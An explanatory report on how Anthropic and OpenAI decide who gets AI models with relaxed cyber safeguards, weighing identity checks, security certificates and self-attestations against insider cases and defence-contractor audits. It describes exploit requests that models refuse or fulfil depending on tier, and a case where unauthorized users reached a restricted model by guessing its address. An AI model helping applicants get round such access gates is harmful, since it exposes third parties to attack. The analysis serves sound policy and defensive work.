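# How far self-attestations and third-party certifications can be relied on to decide who gets AI models with loosened safeguards

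## Who gets loosened AI safeguards, and what they have to show

Companies that sell access to large AI models use safeguards to limit what the models will do. They train the models to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the models' answers and can stop an exchange partway through. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, set up programmes that relax these safeguards for some customers, mainly computer security professionals. Approved customers get permissive access, meaning use of a model with reduced refusals and blocking filters. An access gate is the set of conditions an applicant must meet to get this access.

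The company most wants to know whether a stranger will use the model to protect computers or to break into them, but it cannot see this in advance. It has to decide from an application form, an identity document, some signed statements and perhaps a certificate or two, so the arrangement depends on how reliably those documents indicate what the applicant will do.

### Why general models block security work

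Much of computer security is dual-use work, meaning the same task can serve defenders and attackers. If a bank learns that its web server has a flaw, its engineers may check whether the flaw is dangerous by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. A thief would write much the same code. Anthropic explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that this is why its generally available models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work.

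OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with two example requests. The first was for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or offered a harmless substitute, such as a scanner for affected versions. With safeguards relaxed for a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit. The second request was to run that exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even with relaxed safeguards, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive, built the attack tool and tried it on a local test service.

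Nothing in either request shows who owns the target. A penetration tester, hired by a system's owner to attack it, would type the same words as a criminal. The provider therefore has to consider who sent the request, which is the argument for vetting users before loosening safeguards.

It is also why defenders ask for exceptions. Many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI put numbers on its own share of the problem in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company assembled a set of advanced requests, involving such things as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, and counted how often each model went along with them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests. The same model in the lower tier of OpenAI's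 programme completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the upper tier, completed 95.0%. OpenAI built this test itself and has released newer models since, and the test measures willingness, not whether the answers were any good. But the gap is so wide that the details hardly matter. On the riskiest requests, admission to the lower tier changed almost nothing and admission to the upper tier changed nearly everything. (The lower tier still helped with more ordinary defensive work, because it removed the screening that wrongly interrupted it.)

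An access check can fail by admitting an attacker or refusing a defender, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Anthropic and OpenAI balanced these risks differently in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for wide release, while OpenAI tried to offer its security tools more widely and verify users to keep criminals out, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By October, Anthropic was also accepting applications from individuals, at least for its lowest tier. The evidence applicants must provide now matters more than it did when there were few enough customers to choose by hand.

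### Who vouches for what

A self-attestation is a statement that the applicant has signed but nobody else has checked, such as a firm's declaration that all its staff have passed background checks.

Identity verification establishes only whether applicants are who they claim to be. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona Identities, for this. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a person presents a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, screenshots, digital licences and employee badges are not accepted. The check therefore relies on a government to vouch for the document and on Persona to confirm that the face matches it. The equivalent check for an organisation, known as Know Your Business, covers its legal name, address and registration number. Neither check shows what the person or organisation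 intends to do.

Third-party certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation or person has met a stated standard. Four examples come up repeatedly in applications for permissive access, and they concern rather different things:

- An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate concerns an organisation. The certifier vouches that it runs an information security management system that meets the international standard.
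- A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company's security controls. The Type II version covers how the controls operated over a period as well as how the company designed them.
- The OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) concerns one person, who has passed a practical examination in breaking into systems.
- CREST, an industry body, certifies individual testers and also accredits testing firms.

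A provider can use an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report as evidence that a company protects its own systems, and an OSCP certification as evidence that a person knows how to attack other people's systems. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but a skilled criminal could earn an OSCP legitimately.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes its entry requirements on a help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, which at the start of December 2026 described three tiers, all covering its recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Users do not need to apply for everyday work such as reviewing code, patching known flaws or sorting security alerts, because the general models already do it. The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards, and those for biology and other fields stay on in every tier. Every tier also excludes extortion, election interference, denial-of-service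 attacks, physical damage, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers responding to break-ins, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Security teams can apply, and so can individuals such as independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws. There is no default limit on an organisation's users. Applicants verify their identity or business, describe their work and accept the terms. An organisation also attests that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and that it replaces its API keys, the secret strings programs use to identify themselves to Anthropic, at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which presumably leaves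 little time to do more than verify the applicant and read the form.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require organisations to use phishing-resistant authentication, such as a physical security key, which a fake login page cannot capture. Anthropic will also stop accepting static or long-lived API keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, which gives programs short-lived credentials so that they don't have to store a permanent secret.

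Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission. It also allows penetration testing, imitation of known attackers, and development of exploits and other offensive tools. An organisation may enrol up to 75 users, all from the team named in its application. It attests to six controls: phishing-resistant authentication, weekly replacement of API keys, accounts on its own domain, devices it controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks.

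This tier is also the first to require documents, which vary by the kind of applicant. A company with its own red team (the staff who play the attacker) must first prove that it has a security programme. It can submit a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, evidence of a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least twelve months, or the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector, and must add their listing in the sector's registry. The company then names the team, its leader and its rough size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it shows that the team is real through members' certifications (OSCP, the comparable GPEN, or CREST Registered Tester), published research or talks, or an internal test report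 with the sensitive parts redacted. Government red teams must meet the same requirements, except that they don't have to prove they have a security programme.

A penetration testing firm needs only one proof in its own name. It can hold an accreditation such as CREST, the British government's CHECK scheme, or the American FedRAMP scheme for assessors of cloud services. It can be a full member of FIRST, the international association of incident response teams. Or it can appear in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, either as a body allowed to issue catalogue numbers or with a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must supply all four of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more certified testers, and a contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

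These lists offer alternatives, joined by "or", so a company with an in-house red team could meet every item on the list without any third-party certification. It could submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report and a redacted internal test report, both of which it wrote itself. Anthropic warns that matching the list does not guarantee approval, and it asks for links to sources that it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough, but for some items Anthropic accepts the applicant's own website, including a page where a company lists its certificate.

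Specialized Access, the highest tier, covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. An organisation may enrol up to 25 users. It attests to everything in the Red Team list, plus single sign-on (one company-run login for all services) and managed devices with malware protection. It must also show that it is authorised to test such systems and say what it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and sets no target date. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most grid operators.

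The documents on these lists, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, do little to help a reviewer assess some grounds for refusal. Anthropic wrote in an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page that it also considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and who the work is ultimately for. It takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

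Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval for each service, and a named company officer must sign off.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

In May 2026, OpenAI's programme was called Trusted Access for Cyber. It offered verified defenders a less restricted GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.5-Cyber in limited preview for those who protect critical infrastructure. In August, OpenAI reorganised it into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work: reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations, according to OpenAI's current help page.

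OpenAI has also raised the tier required as its models have improved. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. Even organisations with Red need separate approval to use it, which in practice makes a third tier.

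Most of the requirements for individuals concern the account. OpenAI asks for a paid plan, identity verification and a setting named Advanced Account Security. The setting replaces password login with passkeys or physical keys, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. For Daybreak, at least one of these must be a physical key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for login devices. When the user registers the key, OpenAI checks a signed message from it that identifies the key's model. Engineers also call this message an "attestation", but it is checked by machine and is unrelated to self-attestation. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than OpenAI had first announced. Anyone who switches the protection off can lose access, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply.

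These checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, revoked access for the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations instead fill in an intake form and complete a Know Your Business check with Persona, which Anthropic also uses for identity verification. OpenAI then checks their eligibility and suitability itself. Organisations with access to the Red tier must enforce single sign-on wherever they use it, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

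OpenAI is much vaguer than Anthropic about the documents it wants. Its reviewers may ask about the organisation and its security capabilities, the work it wants to do, the account it will use, and any "verification or trust information" they need. The help page mentions no specific certificate, so a firm cannot tell from it whether a SOC 2 report would help. OpenAI does rely on self-attestation to some extent. In August it listed "legal attestations" among its ways of controlling access, without itemising them, and in May it let organisations attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing instead of using Advanced Account Security.

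Daybreak access is for internal use. Security firms that want to use the models for clients go through a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the partner's access does not pass to the client.

### Which requirements rest on a signature

The table sorts the main requirements by who supplies the evidence. Identity checks are in the middle column with certificates because in both cases the evidence comes from someone other than the applicant.

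| Tier | The applicant attests | An outsider documents or checks | The provider's software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Multi-factor authentication; weekly replacement of API keys | Identity or business registration | API keys that expire within seven days; no API keys after 15 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant authentication; weekly key replacement; company accounts and devices; network limits; background checks; prior approval of tests (in-house and government teams) | Business registration; ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 Type II, OSCP, CREST or another accepted proof | API keys turned off; limit of 75 users |
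| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection | Business registration; review together with the US government | API keys turned off; limit of 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue (individuals) | That the work is lawful and authorised | Identity | Advanced Account Security; check of the hardware key's model |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | "Legal attestations", not itemised | Business identity, through Persona | Access only in projects or roles where an administrator has turned it on; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |

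In the Anthropic rows, Red Team applicants attest that they replace their API keys every week, but Anthropic's Console, where customers manage their accounts, requires them to turn API keys off. Perhaps the attestation is meant for customers who reach the models another way, such as through a cloud provider.

The few entries in the software column nearly all concern logins, keys and the number of users. In Anthropic's Console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses permissive access in every workspace until the number comes down. Such controls work well against outsiders trying to steal an honest customer's account, but much less well against a dishonest customer, who can buy a hardware key as easily as anyone else.

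The controls that would restrain a dishonest customer, or a dishonest employee of an honest one, are mostly in the first column. The applicant's personnel office runs background checks, and limits on outbound traffic sit in the applicant's own network, where Anthropic's software cannot detect them. The same goes for the owner's permission to test, which separates a penetration test from a break-in. For an in-house red team, Anthropic accepts the company's own confirmation that somebody with authority gives that permission.

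## Deciding what the evidence has to show

A provider that loosens a model's safeguards for a customer has to settle three questions. The first is identity, or whether the applicant is who it claims to be. The second is custody, or whether the applicant can stop others from stealing or borrowing its access. The third is intent, or whether the applicant will misuse the access itself, since even a genuine and careful customer may use the model to break into other people's computers. A provider can easily collect a lot of evidence about custody and mistake it for evidence about intent.

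### Identity, custody and intent

Most of what Anthropic requests falls clearly into one of these categories. The passport, the selfie and the business registration number concern identity. Anthropic also wants the name on each piece of evidence to match the applicant's, because a genuine certificate that belongs to another firm is not evidence about the applicant. Multi-factor authentication, short-lived keys, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound traffic concern custody. The remaining items bear on intent, and the applicant supplies all of them: staff background checks, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test, and the description of the work.

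Custody can fail even when a provider picks its customers by hand and none of them has bad intentions. In April 2026 a few members of a private Discord group reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic was restricting the model to about 40 organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that they managed this partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. The group guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

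Security certificates deal with failures of this sort. CSIS, a computer security company that holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, says on its website that the certificate means it has a system for managing risks to the data it owns or handles. The certification body BSI lists a similar certificate in its public register for a firm whose services include "offensive security". BSI certified the firm's information security management system. The audit concerns how well the firm looks after information while it does this work, not whether the owners of the systems it attacks gave permission.

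A criminal firm could do well on much of a security audit. It fears the police and its rivals, so it has reason to lock its laptops, restrict who can log in and change its keys often. A certificate is slight evidence about intent, because a firm that has paid for an audit probably has clients and a reputation to lose. But that evidence is indirect, because it rests on an inference about the firm's situation that the auditor did not check.

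Personal certifications such as the OSCP help a reviewer tell a working penetration tester from someone who only claims to be one, but a skilled person with bad intentions can do more damage than an unskilled one.

### How much a certificate changes the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind. It is the share of trustworthy applicants who have the evidence divided by the share of untrustworthy applicants who have it. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally common in both groups and the reviewer learns nothing from it. The evidence counts in the applicant's favour if the ratio is above 1 and against them if it is below 1.

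Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for permissive access and 20 of them intend to misuse it. Of the 980 honest applicants, 784 (80%) hold a certain security certificate. The provider admits every certificate holder and refuses everyone else. How well this works depends on how many of the 20 also hold the certificate, which the provider doesn't know.

| Untrustworthy applicants who hold the certificate | Likelihood ratio | Admitted | Untrustworthy share of those admitted | Honest applicants refused for each untrustworthy one refused |
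|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (8 of 20) | 2.0 | 784 honest, 8 untrustworthy | about 1.0% | about 16 |
| 75% (15 of 20) | 1.07 | 784 honest, 15 untrustworthy | about 1.9% | about 39 |
| 95% (19 of 20) | 0.84 | 784 honest, 19 untrustworthy | about 2.4% | 196 |

Before the provider applies its rule, 2% of applicants are untrustworthy. If 40% of the untrustworthy applicants hold the certificate, the rule halves their share of those admitted. If 75% hold it, their share hardly changes. If 95% hold it, their share rises, because the rule turns away a fifth of the honest applicants but only a twentieth of the untrustworthy ones. This could happen through adverse selection, in which the people with the most to hide seek a credential most eagerly. The provider would still admit 19 untrustworthy customers instead of 20, but it would refuse 196 honest applicants to keep out one untrustworthy one, and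 it would probably feel safer than before.

The 196 refusals are the same in every row because they depend only on how many honest applicants lack the certificate. The claim that "every serious firm has one" is also only about honest applicants, so it doesn't help much. It shows that the requirement would refuse few honest firms, but we still need to know how many dishonest firms have the certificate too.

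The arithmetic is quicker with odds. At the start there are 980 honest applicants to 20 untrustworthy ones, or 49 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the odds among those who hold the certificate:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 2, the odds go from 49 to 1 to 98 to 1, which is the 1.0% in the table.

The same formula shows how good a certificate would have to be. For a provider to accept no more than one untrustworthy customer in every 1,000, the odds that a certified applicant is honest would have to reach 999 to 1. Honest applicants would then have to be about 20 times as likely as untrustworthy ones to hold the certificate. If 80% of honest applicants hold it, fewer than 4% of untrustworthy ones could, which is less than one of the 20 untrustworthy applicants. It is hard to think of a security certificate on general sale that would keep out more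 than 96% of determined criminal firms.

A provider could ask for more documents instead. Two certificates with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 4 and reduce the untrustworthy share to about 0.5%. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if, within each group, holding one certificate makes an applicant no more likely to hold the other. That is doubtful for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Both deal with a company's security controls, so a dishonest firm that has prepared for one audit has done much of the work for the other, and the second document adds much less evidence than the first.

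The ratio also depends on the question. For custody, the concern is careless applicants rather than malicious ones, and careless firms probably fail security audits more often than careful ones. If, hypothetically, 80% of careful firms and only 20% of careless firms held the certificate, its ratio for custody would be 4. The same certificate could have a ratio close to 1 for intent. A reviewer who gives an applicant a single score for "has ISO/IEC 27001" is confusing custody with intent.

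Few real figures exist for these ratios, but something close exists for criminal records. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases. Each was the largest workplace fraud that a surveyed examiner had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In 88% of cases the perpetrator had no known fraud-related charge or conviction at the time of the offence, and only 4% had a prior conviction. Employers' own records were not much more informative, since 85% of perpetrators had no known history of discipline for fraud.

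With these numbers, the likelihood ratio for a clean record can't exceed 100 divided by 88, or about 1.14, even if every honest person has a clean record. In the invented example, refusing everyone with a record would cut the untrustworthy share from 2% to about 1.8%.

That is probably a little unfair to background checks. Employers reject some people because of a criminal record, and those people never get the chance to commit the fraud that would put them in the survey. Workplace fraud also differs from hacking. And the 88% is about charges and convictions, which isn't quite the same as having "passed" a background check, the description used in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026).

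Still, one plausible reason so many records are clean is that victims often don't refer fraud to law enforcement. They referred 54% of cases in the latest survey, down from 69% in the 2008 edition. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, told Security Management that when employers keep a case to themselves, the fraudster can look for a new job with no record for a background check to find.

ACFE also found that 84% of perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means. Because the survey covered only fraud cases, it doesn't show how many honest employees also live beyond their means. Without that figure, there is no way to calculate a likelihood ratio or to tell whether this sign is more useful than a criminal record.

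### Trusted professionals who did harm

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, helping companies recover from attacks. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked at another firm, DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs for victims. In 2023 the three men carried out ransomware attacks of their own.

They used BlackCat, ransomware that its developers let partners use for a share of the ransom. The three agreed to give the developers 20%, and they got about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Men Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office. Goldberg and Martin each pleaded guilty in December 2025 to one count of conspiracy to obstruct, delay or affect commerce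 by extortion. At the end of April 2026, a federal judge in Florida sentenced each to four years in prison.

In a second scheme, Martino sold BlackCat's attackers confidential information about the negotiating positions of five DigitalMint clients to help them extract the largest possible ransoms. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to one count of conspiring to interfere with commerce by extortion, and in July a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The five clients had paid $75.3 million in total, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. One of them, a nonprofit, paid nearly $26.8 million.

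These men's careers would have looked good to a reviewer. *Ryan Goldberg*, a profile published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, lists more than 15 years' experience, five certifications (two of them from the US Department of Defense), and leadership posts at the consultancies EY and Booz Allen Hamilton. Martino had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015 and had also been at Booz Allen Hamilton.

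DigitalMint told CyberScoop that its controls included background checks. Yet according to court records, Martino was already committing crimes when the company hired him in 2022. DigitalMint learned that he was under investigation only when the Justice Department told it in April 2025, two years after he began betraying its clients. It fired him the next day. CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks* noted that the company is not accused of knowing about the crimes.

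The attacks came well before Anthropic and OpenAI set up their access programmes. Had the programmes existed, Goldberg could have passed an identity check and truthfully described his job as incident response, which is among the main uses that Defense Access covers. Red Team Access might have been harder for him to get, since the certifications on his profile are mostly in forensics and none is in attacking systems.

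Peter Williams had an even stronger claim to trust. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. He later joined Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the intelligence agencies of the United States and four close allies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole at least eight exploit components from April 2022 to August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million. He received $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026.

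The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quotes an FBI official describing Williams's employer as a "cleared defense contractor", which means that the US government had approved it to handle classified material. The company kept the exploits on a secure network, but Williams had legitimate access to the network and used it to take them. Security measures that keep outsiders out give much less protection against people with authorized access.

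Trenchant also misjudged Williams while the thefts were going on. It promoted him to general manager, the security news site Zero Day reported. After the FBI warned in October 2024 that some of Trenchant's tools had reached a foreign broker, the company opened an internal investigation, had Williams oversee it directly, and eventually fired one of his subordinates. If a provider had asked for a senior officer to vouch for Trenchant's use of a model, that officer could easily have been Williams.

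Intentions can also change after a provider has approved somebody. Prosecutors attributed the thefts to a growing desire for money and a better lifestyle, while Williams's lawyer and family told the court that he was depressed and had money troubles. On either account, he may have been honest when Trenchant hired him, so a judgement that he was trustworthy could have been correct then and wrong later.

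These cases show that people with good credentials can cause serious harm, but not how much credentials change the odds of harm. All four men are known because they were convicted, and looking only at convictions leaves out the far larger number of professionals who have the same credentials and never attack anyone. CyberScoop called Martino's case extreme and rare. Testing whether credentials predict good behaviour would require comparing how often people with and without them, in similar jobs, commit these crimes.

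### What credentials still do

There is still a good case for asking for credentials. Although Goldberg, Martin, Martino and Williams were real security professionals, many people who would like to misuse a hacking model are not, and credentials make it harder for them to pose as professionals. Credentials also give the provider a real person or firm to hold to account if something goes wrong.

Documentation requirements would deter many opportunists, though not necessarily every impostor. Someone posing as a small testing firm would have to produce everything Anthropic asks of such firms, including a year-old business registration and two certified testers. That is a lot of work, especially if the reviewer looks up the testers in the certification issuer's directory.

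How much this improves the gate depends on who the untrustworthy applicants are. In the invented example, the 20 untrustworthy applicants could be a mix of impostors and genuine professionals who have turned to crime. Assumed certification rates are 20% for the impostors and 80% for the dishonest professionals, the same as for honest firms. With 15 impostors and 5 professionals, 7 of the 20 get in, and the untrustworthy share of those admitted falls to about 0.9%. With 5 impostors and 15 professionals, 13 get in and the share is about 1.6%. The certificate stops most of the impostors in both cases, but it doesn't separate dishonest professionals from honest ones. The untrustworthy applicants who still get in are also likely to be more skilled than those it stops.

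An impostor will also weigh the time and effort required against the expected gain. A year's wait and a couple of exams are a serious obstacle for an amateur, but much less of one for an organised gang if it can take $75.3 million from five victims. Anthropic also lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to honest firms that sent the wrong document but gives dishonest firms an easy way to learn which evidence works.

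Some attackers who can't pose as a security firm will try to use a real firm's access instead, by stealing a login or befriending a contractor. A security certificate is more useful here, because the question is how well the firm protects its access. It can therefore help keep criminals away from a model even if it provides no evidence of the firm's intentions.

People who abuse trust also face consequences, but these come late. When Goldberg tried to flee abroad, the FBI tracked him through ten countries. The authorities seized $10 million in assets from Martino, and courts ordered Williams to pay a total of $11.3 million to his former employer and its parent company. But DigitalMint learned of the investigation into Martino only about two years after he began betraying its clients. Williams sold exploits for more than three years and continued after the FBI interviewed him. Victims may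 also not get their money back. In the cases ACFE collected, 56% of the victim organisations recovered nothing.

Much of this accountability comes from the identity check rather than the certificate, since a passport gives investigators a name just as well as an exam result does. Investigators also need a record of what the customer did with the model. Partly for this purpose, Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data. However, organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without data retention. If one of their employees misused the model, investigators would presumably have to rely heavily on the organisation's own logs.

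A credential gives its holder something to lose. While Martino was awaiting trial, his release terms barred him from working in cybersecurity, which would mean little to someone who never had a career in the field. Whether the threat of such a loss deters people depends on how likely they think it is. It did not deter Williams, who, according to prosecutors, earned more than $2.25 million from his job at Trenchant during the years he was stealing from the company.

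## Weighing a signed self-attestation

Anybody can sign a statement in seconds, whether or not it is true, so the weight a reviewer gives it should depend on how often such statements prove true when checked. American defence contractors are a useful test case because they have vouched for their own computer security for years, and government assessors have later checked some of them. The contractors also vouch for some of the same controls that Anthropic asks applicants to attest to, such as multi-factor authentication.

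### How defence contractors grade themselves

Contractors for the US Department of Defense often hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data with military uses. It is not secret, but their contracts require them to protect it by following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the government's standards institute. DIBCAC (2020), the Pentagon centre that assesses contractors' cybersecurity, gave 31 December 2017 as the deadline for compliance. A company bidding for a contract has to attest that it meets the requirements or will meet them, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

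The contractor also reports a score. It starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how serious the gap is, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Reporting Your DoD Self Assessment (SPRS) Score*. The lowest possible score is −203, so a contractor that scores zero has lost 110 of the 313 points it could lose. In a basic assessment, the contractor calculates the score itself and enters it in a government database. If it has gaps, it adds the date by which it expects to close them.

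MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A company with that score has missed at most six of the 110 requirements. In July 2022 an outside consultant told MORSECORP that its score was −142. It had failed to implement 78% of the requirements, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). The company left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It later admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

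MORSECORP also admitted that from 2018 until January 2021, the month it reported the 104, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of the systems concerned. It is hard to see how a company could have scored itself accurately without one. In principle, MORSECORP's security could also have got worse in the eighteen months between the two scores, which could explain some of the difference.

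A reviewer looking at the score of 104 would have had no reason to doubt it. The settlement resolved a lawsuit by a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the money. Foley & Lardner pointed out that the settlement doesn't indicate any breach of protected information, so a customer who checked the score only after an incident might not have found the problem for a long time.

### What the assessors found

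MORSECORP could be an unusual case. The broadest figure comes from John Ellis, then DIBCAC's director, in README's article *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* (about 2022). He said three-quarters of the 220 contractors his assessors had examined over three years had failed to implement baseline controls and had to sign an agreement to fix them. PubKGroup also reported him as saying that only 25% of the companies assessed were compliant.

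Ellis's figure shows that a reviewer who took "we comply or will comply" to mean "we comply" would usually have been wrong about these companies. It doesn't show that three-quarters of the contractors lied. Some may have been open about their gaps, since the rules also accept a plan to meet a requirement later. The figure counts companies that fell short, so a company with one gap may count the same as a company with eighty. Measuring the accuracy of self-scores would require comparing each contractor's own score with the assessor's, which the figure doesn't provide.

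The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found much the same on a smaller scale. Auditors picked 26 of 12,075 contractors with large contracts and found nine of them suitable for assessment. All nine had deficiencies, though the auditors did not pick a statistical sample, so the result can't be extended to the other contractors. The contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements before awarding a contract.

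The inspector general's 2023 report summarized five such audits, which covered 29 contractors, and five fraud investigations. Some of the failures involved controls relevant to an access gate. In four of the five audits, contractors did not enforce multi-factor authentication or strong passwords. In three of the audits and four of the investigations, they did not produce and review records of user activity on their systems. An AI provider that keeps no data of its own would depend on such records. The investigations concerned companies already suspected of making false statements, so we can infer little from them about contractors in general.

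A signature is stronger evidence when fewer unqualified applicants are willing to give it. Suppose 100 companies apply and 25 have the required controls, the same proportion as in Ellis's figure. If all 100 sign, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reviewer learns nothing. If two-thirds of the other 75 refuse to sign a false statement, 50 companies sign and the ratio is 3. The signature is then useful evidence, but a reviewer who relied on it alone would still approve 25 companies that lack the controls. The share of qualified applicants is probably higher for permissive access, because Anthropic's lowest tier asks organisations about two controls rather than 110.

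### Why companies get their own scores wrong

Contractors often admit to gaps. In a survey of 302 of them reported by MeriTalk (2026), the average self-reported score was 51 out of a possible 110. One reason may be that contractors can admit a gap and promise to fix it without necessarily losing the work. An applicant for permissive access who must answer "yes" to get in has much less reason to be frank.

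Many contractors also doubt their own scores. Only 65% of those that had submitted a score were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier and 94% in 2024. Confidence fell over the past year even as average scores rose from 33 to 51, perhaps because companies checked more carefully as outside assessments approached.

The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the companies doing those outside assessments, also had to meet the 110 requirements. It admitted that its self-assessments, too, were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. The Cyber AB (2026) blamed a conflict of interest. The IT staff who do the assessing report to the company's leaders, who may treat every gap the staff report as evidence that the staff have done their jobs badly.

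The Cyber AB exists to support outside assessment, so this admission helps its case. The organization also declared self-attestation a failed method, which goes further than the evidence above supports. But its explanation is plausible. A manager can sign a false statement in good faith because a subordinate was too optimistic, and may never learn it was false.

### Outside assessment, and why the Pentagon paused it

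After the inspector general's 2019 audit, the Pentagon responded to unreliable self-scores by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The security requirements for most contractors already existed by then. CMMC added a way to verify that companies met them, in many cases through an assessment by a private firm.

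Industry objected to the cost and complexity, and the Pentagon scaled the programme back. By its 2021 figures, about 40,000 of some 220,000 companies would have needed an outside assessment. Another 40,000 with less critical information and 140,000 with only basic contract information would have continued to assess themselves. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) set out four phases over three years.

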